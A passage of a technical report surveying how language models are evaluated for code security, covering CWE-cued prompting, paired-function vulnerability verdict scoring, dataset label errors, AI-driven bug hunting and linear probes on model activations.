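Weaknesses relevant to this task:

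In a path traversal vulnerability (CWE-22), a file name from the user can lead outside the allowed directory. To prevent this, the code should resolve the full path before checking it and reject any path outside that directory.

CWE-59 Link Following
  Risk: a link in the directory can point to a file elsewhere.
  - Check the file that the link leads to.

CWE-73 External Control of File Name or Path
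  Risk: the user decides which file the program opens.
  - Accept only names of known documents.

Apply these mitigations in your code.
```

The two lines under CWE-22 in this prompt describe the repaired function from the start of the report almost step by step, so a secure result would not show that the model knew the defence. The informative version keeps only the names and numbers.

Xu and colleagues tested that version and several others on CyberNative, a dataset of programming requests in C++, Java and Python, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. The table shows the percentage of programs judged safe.

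| Prompt | Judged safe (%) |
|---|---|
| General request for secure code | 33.9 |
| Cue with randomly chosen weaknesses | 44.2 |
| Self-repair | 54.9 |
| Selected weaknesses, names and numbers only | 88.0 |
| Full BRACE cue | 91.2 |

Most prompting studies lack a control like the random cue. Because it has the same form as the real cue, it shows that any list of weaknesses adds about 10 points and that a relevant list adds far more. The descriptions and defences add only 3 points to the bare names. So on this dataset, the models could already produce nearly all the defences that the judge checked for, and mainly needed the prompt to name the relevant danger. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o, where naming the correct CWE worked almost as well as explaining it.

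In the first version of the study, CodeLlama-7B did best when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses. With 100, its safe rate on C++ fell back below 40%, probably because the other entries obscured the relevant one.

### Who supplies the judgement

Writing secure code requires knowing at least which risk applies to the task and how to prevent it. The result with names alone is good evidence that the models knew how to prevent the risks, but little evidence that they could identify which risk applied, because the selector had already done that. The selector is itself a model, and if it is more capable than the model writing the code, it may be supplying knowledge that the writing model lacks.

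A comparison of the method's two versions supports this worry. The first version had no selector model. It turned the task and every CWE entry into vectors and picked the entries whose vectors were closest to the task's. Its cues produced safe code 63.4% of the time, compared with 42.7% for random weaknesses and 30.3% for a general request. In the revised version, the score with selected weaknesses rose to 91.2%, while the scores for random weaknesses and the general request barely changed. Better selection is therefore the most likely reason for the increase, though other details may also have changed.

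The selector doesn't need to be exact. Its top three picks included the weakness on the dataset's label in 58% of tasks. Even if all those tasks produced safe code, about four in five of the rest must have done so too. In many of the rest, the selector probably picked a closely related weakness. For example, a task might be labeled CWE-120 (copying into a buffer without checking the size) when the selector picks CWE-787 (writing past the end of a buffer), and the same fix deals with both.

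To settle the question, researchers could score each model twice, once when it chooses the weaknesses itself and once when a stronger selector chooses them. If the scores match, the model writing the code had both kinds of knowledge. Yan and colleagues' hints come close to this test. GPT-4o could usually name the risk, but CodeLlama-7B usually could not.

### When the programs have to run

The large gains on CyberNative also depend on how Xu and colleagues scored the code. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to classify code as safe or unsafe. It correctly classified 95.5% of the dataset's own programs, but only 83.8% of 142 Python programs that a model had written and humans had labelled. In that sample it mislabelled about as many safe programs as unsafe ones, so the share it judged safe was about right. Under a different prompt, the two kinds of error might not cancel, and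 the measured share of safe code could be wrong.

The dataset's requests are a bigger problem, because some of them call for unsafe code. In an example printed by Xu and colleagues, the user wants a C++ program that uses `strcpy` to copy a long string into an array of 10 characters. A model that follows the request writes code that overflows the array. The version that counts as safe uses `strncpy` instead and cuts the string short, against the user's instructions. The example text, "This is a long string", doesn't even fit the 20-character array the request specifies for it, so a standard C++ compiler rejects both versions. The judge reads code without running it, and neither problem affects its score.

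This also explains why the best commercial models do so badly when the request doesn't mention security. In the first version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote safe C++ 4.9% of the time with a plain prompt and 94.4% of the time with a general request for secure code. Much of that difference may arise because the request for secure code allows the model to depart from the user's wording.

BRACE helps less on benchmarks that run the programs and attack them. On CWEval, the rate was 49.7% with no security instruction, 61.9% with a general request and 69.6% with BRACE. On BaxBench, with a single model, the rates were 33.8%, 37.3% and 42.2%. BRACE's gain over a general request was 57 points on CyberNative, 8 on CWEval and 5 on BaxBench. Unlike some CyberNative requests, the CWEval tasks never require unsafe code, and a cue about path traversal can't fix an application that fails to start.

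Real projects are harder still. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested three prompts with coding agents on tasks from existing code repositories. One gave a generic security reminder, one had the agent choose the relevant weakness itself, and one named the true CWE. Even naming the true CWE raised the share of correct and secure solutions only slightly, and the share of working solutions fell most when agents chose the weakness. The prompts were deliberately simple, so a better one might do more. But Xu and colleagues tested only short, self-contained programs, whereas in a large project an agent that knows the name of a weakness must still work out which file to look at and what the calling code guarantees.

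### Why studies disagree about general requests

In Xu and colleagues' results, commercial models wrote safe code 84.3% of the time with a general request, up from 21.8% with a plain prompt, while open models reached only 33.9%. Some commercial models responded much less than others. In the first version of the study, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 25.4% on Python with a general request and 71.8% with the cue, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 91.5% and 100%. A newer release can also respond less than an older one. With the general request, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on C++ and GPT-5.5 only 64.8%.

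The choice of tasks and scoring matters at least as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced flawed code 88.2% of the time under CIPHER's secure wording, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote safe Python 91.5% of the time when Xu and colleagues asked for secure code. One release is unlikely to account for most of that difference. CIPHER checks for 58 types of cryptographic flaw and counts a program as flawed if it has any of them, whereas the CyberNative judge was trained on pairs of answers that usually differ in one obvious mistake. The labels in that judge's training data are also open to dispute, since GPT-5.5 flagged 305 of 400 programs labelled safe.

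"General request" also covers very different prompts. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* uses a single sentence about following best practices, *Broken by Default* mentions integer overflow, and CIPHER lists requirements for the task. Comparing rates from different studies therefore can't show which wording is best. The useful comparisons keep the model, tasks and scoring the same, as Xu and colleagues did with their random cue.

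## Ask for a verdict on code and score the answer

Instead of asking a model to write code, a researcher can show it a finished function, ask whether the function is vulnerable and compare the reply with a label. This avoids the problem of broken programs, but the researcher must now decide how to interpret the reply and what to count. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured how much such decisions matter for 68 models. They used seven of these, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, through an online service. The other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters that they ran themselves.

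### Getting a yes or no

A written verdict in a fixed form is the easiest reply to score. Cichoń and Dmitruk told every model to begin with a line reading exactly "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", and then to justify the verdict briefly. A short program extracted that line.

When the verdict comes first, a model without a separate reasoning stage commits to it before writing the justification, because models write from left to right. Models that reason in a separate block before answering don't have this problem. With the others, the researcher has to ask for the verdict on the last line so that it follows the reasoning.

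The token limit also needs to leave enough room for reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its replies, and with 4,096 tokens the share fell to 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1 needed 32,768 tokens to reach a similarly low share. Leaving out replies without a verdict inflates the score of a model that gives none on the hardest functions. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) therefore reports two scores, one over valid replies only and one that counts a pair as solved only if every function in it received a valid and correct answer.

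A second model can also act as a judge that reads the whole analysis and decides what it concluded. Three open judges agreed with the verdict line on 97% to 99.9% of a typical model's replies. Judges are less reliable when a reply contains no verdict. Grok 4.3, as a judge, labelled all 86 empty replies it received "not vulnerable". A strict program can fail too. Cichoń and Dmitruk's program missed 14% of one small model's verdicts because the model put the word "vulnerable" in bold.

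A logit readout takes a score from the model's token probabilities instead of a written answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk put the question "Does this code contain a security vulnerability? Answer Yes or No." after the function and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the answer would begin. If the probability of "Yes" is 92% for a vulnerable function and 85% for its fix, the written answer would be "yes" both times, but the score still ranks the two correctly. Within-pair ranking measures the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function gets the higher score. It is an easier test than a verdict because it needs no threshold between safe and unsafe.

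The two methods can give very different results for the same model. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before writing a verdict, it called 38% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable. In the logit readout, which is taken before the model reasons, it favoured "Yes" for nearly all of them. A researcher can combine the methods by letting the model reason and then reading the probabilities only where the verdict begins.

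Replies also vary from one attempt to the next. Cichoń and Dmitruk collected three per function and kept the majority verdict. If a model answers "vulnerable" with probability q on each attempt, the majority of three is "vulnerable" with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.97 for q = 0.9 and 0.35 for q = 0.4. Voting makes the verdict more consistent, but it does so by making the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. It can also hide a difference between two functions. If q is 0.4 for a vulnerable function and 0.1 for its fix, the majority verdict will usually be "not vulnerable" for both, but the share of "vulnerable" answers over many attempts would distinguish them.

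### Why the test needs the fixed function

Cichoń and Dmitruk's main test used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions but also 84% of the fixed versions. The self-review tests by Sun and colleagues and by Blain and Noiseux contained no sound code, so they can't rule out a similarly high rate of false alarms.

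Adding unrelated safe functions helps less than one might expect, because they differ from the vulnerable ones in many ways that have nothing to do with security, and a classifier can use those differences to score well. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, a simple classifier given only the word counts of each function, without the code's structure, scored about as well as leading vulnerability detectors on widely used datasets. A vulnerable function and its fix share nearly all their words, so pairing them removes most of these cues. If the prompt includes worked examples, the researcher must also keep both functions of every example pair out of the test.

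For each pair, the model can flag the vulnerable function and clear the fixed version (correct), do the opposite (reversed), flag both, or clear both. Pair-correct is the share of pairs with the correct outcome.

### A baseline that ignores the code

Consider a model that flags every function with the same probability p, whatever the code contains, and treats the two functions of a pair independently. Here p is its flag rate. The outcomes follow by multiplication:

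both flagged = p²

both cleared = (1 − p)²

correct = reversed = p(1 − p)

Many papers instead report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). Among n pairs there are n vulnerable and n fixed functions. The baseline flags pn of each, so it has pn true positives, pn false positives and (1 − p)n missed flaws. Its precision is always one half and its recall is p, which gives

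F1 = 2pn / (2pn + pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

| Flag rate p | Both flagged | Both cleared | Correct | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

As the baseline flags more code as vulnerable, its F1 rises while its pair-correct score falls to zero. A program that prints "vulnerable" for everything gets the best F1 in the table but never distinguishes vulnerable code from its fixed version.

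Pair-correct is also misleading because it ignores reversed pairs. A coin toss for each function gets a quarter of the pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models did worse than that. But a coin also reverses a quarter of the pairs, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. Random guessing gets a net score of zero at every flag rate. *VulInstruct* (2025) uses a similar pair score that penalises reversed answers.

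### What 68 models did

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested the seven online models on five published sets of pairs and on their own pooled set. Across the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, pair-correct ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions. Its rank correlation with pair-correct was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero.

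The table gives results per 1,000 pairs of the pooled set. The column before F1 shows correct pairs as a percentage of all pairs in which the model gave two different answers. The baseline would score 50% on this measure.

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | Right when answers differ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 254 | 37 | 530 | 179 | 87% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 207 | 112 | 443 | 237 | 65% | 0.59 |
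| Claude Opus 4.8 | 177 | 19 | 533 | 271 | 90% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 173 | 47 | 670 | 100 | 79% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 111 | 19 | 819 | 51 | 85% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 102 | 34 | 411 | 453 | 75% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 56 | 674 | 188 | 59% | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 by a small margin, but one of the lowest counts of correct pairs. It flagged 930 of the vulnerable functions and 838 of the fixed ones, a flag rate of 1,768/2,000, or 0.884. A baseline that flagged functions at random at that rate would flag both functions in 781 pairs, clear both in 13, and produce 103 correct and 103 reversed pairs. GPT-5.2 produced only slightly more correct pairs (111) but far fewer reversed ones (19), so it was not guessing. In the other 870 pairs, it gave the vulnerable and fixed functions the same verdict.

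The small Qwen3-8B has a higher pair-correct score than Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the six benchmarks. But Opus reverses far fewer pairs, and its net score is higher on three benchmarks, while Qwen's is higher on two and they tie on one.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's zero. All 37 are open models of at most 36 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Most of the 37 still differed from the baseline in one way, since 64 of the 68 models gave both functions of a pair the same answer more often than independent guesses would. Their verdicts depend on the code, but mostly on the part that both versions share. Fine-tuning on vulnerability data doesn't seem to fix this. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight models and 15 fine-tuned variants on 834 samples from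 the Linux kernel, and the best result was 52.1%, against 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning mainly moved the threshold at which a model answered "vulnerable".

The other decisions mattered less than the choice of metric. Reading replies with a judge instead of a program changed pair-correct by 0.001 for the median model. The exceptions were models whose text contradicted their verdict line. For example, a version of gpt-oss-20b altered not to refuse requests wrote "vulnerable" for nearly everything, and using judges raised its pair-correct from 0.006 to at least 0.16. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased its pair-correct from 0.067 to 0.089. With only 90 pairs, that increase could be chance, so the evidence that output length doesn't matter is thin.

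The most serious gap in the study is that Cichoń and Dmitruk used one prompt. Changes of wording had large effects in several of the experiments on writing code, and the study doesn't rule out similar effects on verdicts. They cite a multi-agent pipeline that first writes down how the code is supposed to behave. It got 64% of 435 pairs right, about three times the best result of any single untuned model given only a function.

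### Wrong labels

A low score reflects a model's ability only if the labels are right. Most datasets take a commit (a recorded change to a project) that fixed a security flaw and label every function it changed as vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the compression library Zstandard, where one such commit changed four functions. The dataset BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but only one lacked a check on the size of the output buffer. The commit merely added debugging messages to the other three. The correct verdict on those three is the same before and after the commit, so a model that gives that verdict both times is still marked wrong on the before-and-after pair.

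Zhang and Chen audited all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. Agents running Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilt the historical program, wrote an input meant to trigger the suspected flaw and ran it on the old and the repaired versions. The agents could reject a label only if the test had demonstrably reached the disputed code and the source showed why no flaw appeared there. The last column is from *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* and shows how many of 100 sampled functions two security researchers judged to be really vulnerable.

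| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label rejected | Undecided or not tested | Hand check, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% | 39 |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% | 65 |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% | not sampled |

The audit is reasonably reliable. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 decisions without knowing the agents' conclusions, and they agreed with the agents on at least 90% in every group. On BigVul, the agents agreed with the earlier hand labels 77% of the time, as often as two human teams agreed with each other.

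Wrong labels therefore can't be the main reason for low scores on PrimeVul, where the seven online models got only 7% to 18% of pairs right. But Zhang and Chen confirm a label if the old function has a real defect, even if the "fixed" version still has it. In such a pair, the correct answer is to flag both functions. Their published figures don't show how often that happens.

### Functions that nobody can judge alone

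Even when the labels are correct, a function can't be judged on its own if the decisive code lies outside it, as it did for all 151 vulnerable functions in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 52% of the cases required knowing what a called function does, and 40% to 47% required knowing what arguments callers pass in. One function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. A reader who sees only this function can't know whether every caller has already excluded zero.

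Assuming that callers may pass anything is enough to tell the vulnerable version of `read_document` from the repaired one, and the same is true of many similar pairs. But under that assumption, a repaired function is often still vulnerable for some other reason, such as a second argument that it doesn't check. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked whether the function contains any vulnerability, so a model that flags both versions may have a defensible reason each time. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* describes the reverse problem, in which the repair looks trivial without knowing what the surrounding code does.

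Scoring the explanation as well as the verdict deals with part of this. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, had a judge model write a checklist for each function from the published description of the flaw and the change that fixed it. For the vulnerable version, the explanation must identify the right type of flaw, the lines that the fix later changed and how the flaw arises. For the fixed version, it must identify the new safeguard and not report the original flaw. Scored this way, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 22.5% of pairs and the much smaller Qwen3-4B passed 7.5%. Scoring verdicts alone usually separates strong and weak models less clearly.

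Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well human experts do on their pairs, so the highest possible score from the function text alone is unknown. It is probably well above what the models' verdicts achieve, since a linear probe on the activations of several of these models ranked pairs much better than the models' verdicts did.

### What models find when they can run the code

In the same year, models found real flaws in the heavily tested Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 read risky code and reported problems much as in a benchmark, produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla then built a system in which a model searches the project, forms a hypothesis about a bug, and writes and runs a test case to check it. With Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model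 first released only to selected organisations for defensive work, this system found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Anthropic ran similar searches on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first careful review, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, judged 1,587 of 1,752 serious findings valid (90.6%). By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). That percentage doesn't cover the full list of 37,966 candidates, which includes every distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). If the firms received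 the most convincing candidates first, the rate for the rest will be lower.

OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. ITPro (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* that GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,726 of them. Zibaeirad and Vieira's models did barely better than chance on the same project.

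Some evidence comes from outside the laboratories. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Those with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is less favourable. It cites a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months, out of thousands reported. Anthropic counted 629 fixes for the 5,087 flaws it had reported. It sent 3,225 of those reports straight to maintainers without outside review, and warns that they may include false positives. The number of fixes is low mostly because people take a long time to check and repair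 code.

### How both results can be true

The benchmark and the bug hunt measure different things. An agent searching a project for bugs can read the callers and type definitions that are missing when a benchmark shows it a single function. It can also skip code it isn't sure about, whereas a benchmark marks the agent wrong on every function it can't decide. In a bug hunt, nobody scores the agent on the repaired versions or knows how many flaws it missed.

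The largest difference is probably the test case. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and a model flags 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the sound ones, as GPT-5.2 did. It would report 93 real flaws among about 8,400 alarms, so roughly 1% of its reports would be right. Now suppose the model must also write a test that triggers each flaw, and that it succeeds for half of the real flaws and none of the false alarms. It would then report about 46 real flaws and no false ones. Its judgement would be no better, and it would have to attempt about 8,400 tests.

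Mozilla's basic instruction involves the same trade-off. It tells the model that there is a bug in a given part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. This would be a bad way to ask for a verdict, because it pushes the flag rate towards 1, but it works here because running the code weeds out the mistakes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up automated testing, and the results helped filter out weak candidates.

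A test can also raise a false alarm. In Zhang and Chen's first attempt on the Zstandard function, the testing code itself wrote outside the buffer, triggering an alarm unrelated to the library. They caught this because they required the fault to occur inside the function under test.

Better models also explain part of the difference, since neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6 Cyber was among the 68. But Mozilla's system was already finding previously unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 got only 9% to 19% of pairs right on the six benchmarks. Access to the project and the ability to run code must therefore account for much of the gap. The model still mattered a great deal, because Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though it was also improving the system around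 the model during those months.

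## Train a probe on the model's activations

Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear probes on six of their open models, using the same 1,000 pairs as in the verdict test. They compared the methods by how often each ranked the two functions in a pair correctly. The written verdicts did so for 50% to 57% of pairs (counting ties as half correct), the logit readout for 45% to 55%, and the probes for 81% or 82%. A rule that always picks the shorter function does even better than the probes, so scores like these need a check for shortcuts before they are taken as evidence of knowledge about security.

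Training a probe requires access to the model's weights. Tillman and Mossing could probe a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) because they work at OpenAI. Outsiders can probe only models with downloadable weights.

### Collect vulnerable-fixed pairs

Several probing studies use SVEN, a set of 803 pairs that He and Vechev (2023) describe in *Large Language Models for Code*. They started from three larger collections of security fixes and checked the commits by hand, because the automatic labels were often wrong. One commit was labelled a path traversal fix because its message contained "path" and "fix", but it only renamed a directory. They also left out fixes that make sense in only one project. Their method for making models write secure code worked better when they trained it on SVEN than on about 19 times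 as much unfiltered data.

Careful checking keeps the dataset small. SVEN covers nine CWEs, with 43 to 204 pairs each. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) used SVEN alongside larger datasets, the main one containing 1,618 pairs of C functions. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained on 3,789 pairs from PrimeVul.

### Turn each function into one vector

Running a function through the model produces one vector per token at every layer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector, so a 600-token function yields about 60 million numbers. The researcher has to reduce these to one vector h per function, which means choosing a layer and a way to combine the tokens. If a₁ to a_S are the vectors of the S tokens at the chosen layer, the usual options are:

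last token: h = a_S

mean: h = (a₁ + … + a_S) / S

maximum: hⱼ = the largest value of coordinate j among a₁, …, a_S

The last token is a good choice only if the model has carried the relevant information to the end of the text. In `read_document`, the last token is part of `f.read()`, and the model may not have summarised the function's safety there. The mean uses every token but dilutes local evidence, since a missing check that affects five of 600 tokens contributes less than 1% of the average. The maximum keeps strong local signals but tends to grow with the length of the function.

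Melo and colleagues gave eight models bare C code. Training the probe on the mean of the token activations, rather than on the last token's, raised the AUC by 0.117. The AUC is the probability that a random vulnerable function scores above a random fixed one, so 0.5 is chance. The choice of model mattered far less, as the eight models' best scores differed by less than 0.02. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared several ways of pooling activations on SVEN's Python functions, and some form of maximum worked best for all five models. Lbath and Amini used attention pooling, in which the probe learns how to weight the tokens. Replacing this with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the evidence for a flaw is probably concentrated in a few tokens.

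Tillman and Mossing found the opposite ranking, with the mean much worse than the last token. They worked on other tasks, such as detecting violent content, and put a question after the passage, so the last token was the point where the model was about to answer. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on what the model reads after the code.

Middle layers usually work best. On Qwen2.5-7B, Melo and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.61 at layer 3, 0.65 at layer 19 and 0.60 at the last layer. The last layers mostly prepare the prediction of the next word, which may explain the drop.

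Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the score. A probe that guesses by coin toss has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight of ten test functions right. If the probes for 48 layers all guessed this way independently, the chance that at least one reached that score would be 1 − 0.945⁴⁸, or 93%. The layers of a real model resemble one another, so the effect is smaller, but the researcher should still choose the layer without looking at the test set. Wiryadi chose by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others. The AUC of the chosen setting for Devstral, an open coding model, was 0.846 in cross-validation but 0.771 on held-out functions. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it didn't drop.

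### Fit the classifier

The standard probe is a logistic regression, which turns the vector into a probability:

p(vulnerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

With yᵢ = 1 for a vulnerable function and −1 for a fixed one, the fit chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)))

The sum penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, which is called regularisation, and a smaller C makes this penalty count for more. Probes need regularisation because they have far more weights than training examples. In d dimensions, a plane can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. With 150 functions and 3,584 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random. Strong regularisation is common. Wiryadi's search selected C = 0.01 for every model, while Tillman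 and Mossing found 0.001 best. Principal component analysis (PCA) can also help, by replacing the thousands of coordinates with the roughly 50 directions along which the examples vary most.

In Python, the whole procedure is short. `functions`, `labels` and `projects` are lists with one entry per function.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
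from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold, cross_val_predict
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

def vector(code, layer):
    tokens = tokenizer(code, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**tokens, output_hidden_states=True)
    a = out.hidden_states[layer][0]         # one row per token
    return a.mean(dim=0).float().cpu().numpy()  # a[-1] for the last token

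X = np.stack([vector(code, layer=19) for code in functions])
probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=1000))
scores = cross_val_predict(probe, X, labels, groups=projects,
                           cv=GroupKFold(5), method="decision_function")
```

### Split the data by project

The `groups` argument keeps each project entirely in training or entirely in testing. Functions from one project share names, style and helper functions, so a probe can do well on a familiar project for reasons that don't carry over to new ones. Cichoń and Dmitruk split this way, and so does Wiryadi. Lbath and Amini found that accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points when no project appeared in both training and testing. Accuracy fell further with a split by date. PrimeVul's test functions are newer than its training functions, and accuracy on them was about 6 points lower than in cross-validation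 (60.0% against 66.2% for the model GLM-5.3-Flash).

Splitting by project also keeps the two functions of a pair together. Separating them is a leak, but it can lower the score. If the vulnerable `read_document` is in the training set and its fix is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the vulnerable version will label the nearly identical fix vulnerable too. Melo and colleagues report that keeping pairs together added 0.055 to the AUC with the last token and 0.016 with the mean.

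### Set a threshold

To turn a probe's score into a verdict, the researcher must set a threshold, and this is the least solved step. If a probe gives one vulnerable function 0.7 and its fix 0.6, and another vulnerable function 0.4 and its fix 0.3, it ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold classifies all four functions correctly.

Melo and colleagues found this pattern in all eight models. Along the direction from the average fixed function to the average vulnerable one, the vulnerable function came out ahead in 87% to 88% of pairs, yet the AUC for single functions peaked at about 0.65. A simple model shows what this implies. Let a fixed function's score vary between functions with standard deviation σ, and let the flaw add an amount with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If both follow bell curves, then with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution

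within-pair ranking = Φ(μ / τ)

AUC = Φ(μ / √(2σ² + τ²))

Substituting 0.875 and 0.648 gives σ ≈ 1.8μ, so the difference between ordinary functions is nearly twice the difference the flaw makes. Melo and colleagues suggest using such a probe in code review, where the old version of a function is available for comparison.

The threshold also has to account for how rare vulnerable functions are. Training on pairs sets the probe's scores as if half of all functions were vulnerable. If the true share is 1%, a well-calibrated probe's score w · h + b should be lowered by ln 99, about 4.6, before it is converted to a probability. Even then, most alarms would be false, as with GPT-5.2's verdicts. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Lbath and Amini's probe flagged 60% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the fixed ones, so at a true share of 1% only about 1.5% of its alarms would be right. But such a probe takes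 only about one second per function, so its scores could be used to choose which functions a slower agent examines first.

### Nine flaws and three model sizes

Yu and colleagues applied this procedure to SVEN with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained a separate probe for each of the nine weakness types on 50 to 150 functions, using the activations at the last token. The model received the same yes-or-no prompt as for the written verdict, including the weakness description and the four worked examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the nine types.

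| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Linear probe, code without worked examples | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| Linear probe, full prompt | 69 | 79 | 82 |
| Linear probe after PCA, full prompt | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Small neural network, full prompt | 72 | 77 | 80 |

The full prompt improved the probe at every size, by 3, 11 and 7 points, even though the same prompt had produced written answers no better than chance. The text before the code changes the activations on the code, and the probe can use that change even when the written answer doesn't reflect it. A researcher can therefore combine prompting and probing.

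Yu and colleagues credit the worked examples for the gain, but they write that the input for the weaker probe "only includes the code". If that input also left out the question, its last token was not the point where the model was about to answer, and this difference could account for much of the gain. Tillman and Mossing found more direct support for combining prompting with probing, as adding a question about the category improved their probes considerably, especially with little training data. Placing the question only after the passage also saves computing time, since the model can process a function once and then add nine short questions about nine weaknesses. Lbath and Amini saw less benefit from context. Removing everything but the function lowered performance by 1.9 points, a difference too small to rule out chance.

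### Replies without an answer

The 14B model scored 40%, worse than a coin toss, mainly because 27% of its replies contained no usable answer and Yu and colleagues counted those as wrong. The model was right on 25% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the fixed ones. For every 100 functions of each kind, that is 80 correct answers out of 146 usable replies (200 − 54), or 55%. This figure may overstate how well the model would do on all the functions if it failed to answer the hardest ones, but it is the better estimate of how accurate its usable answers were.

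The missing answers were concentrated in two types. The table gives the 14B model's results, with unusable replies averaged over vulnerable and fixed functions.

| Weakness | Programs in SVEN | Main language | No usable answer (%) | Right among usable answers (%) | Probe right, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 408 | Python | 85 | 68 | 10 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 290 | C/C++ | 14 | 55 | 6 |
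| Command injection (CWE-78) | 212 | Python | 16 | 52 | 9 |
| Null pointer use (CWE-476) | 156 | C/C++ | 2 | 54 | 6 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 128 | C/C++ | 16 | 58 | 8 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 114 | Both | 69 | 53 | 8 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 112 | C/C++ | 15 | 57 | 8 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 100 | Python | 14 | 58 | 10 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 86 | C/C++ | 15 | 49 | 9 |

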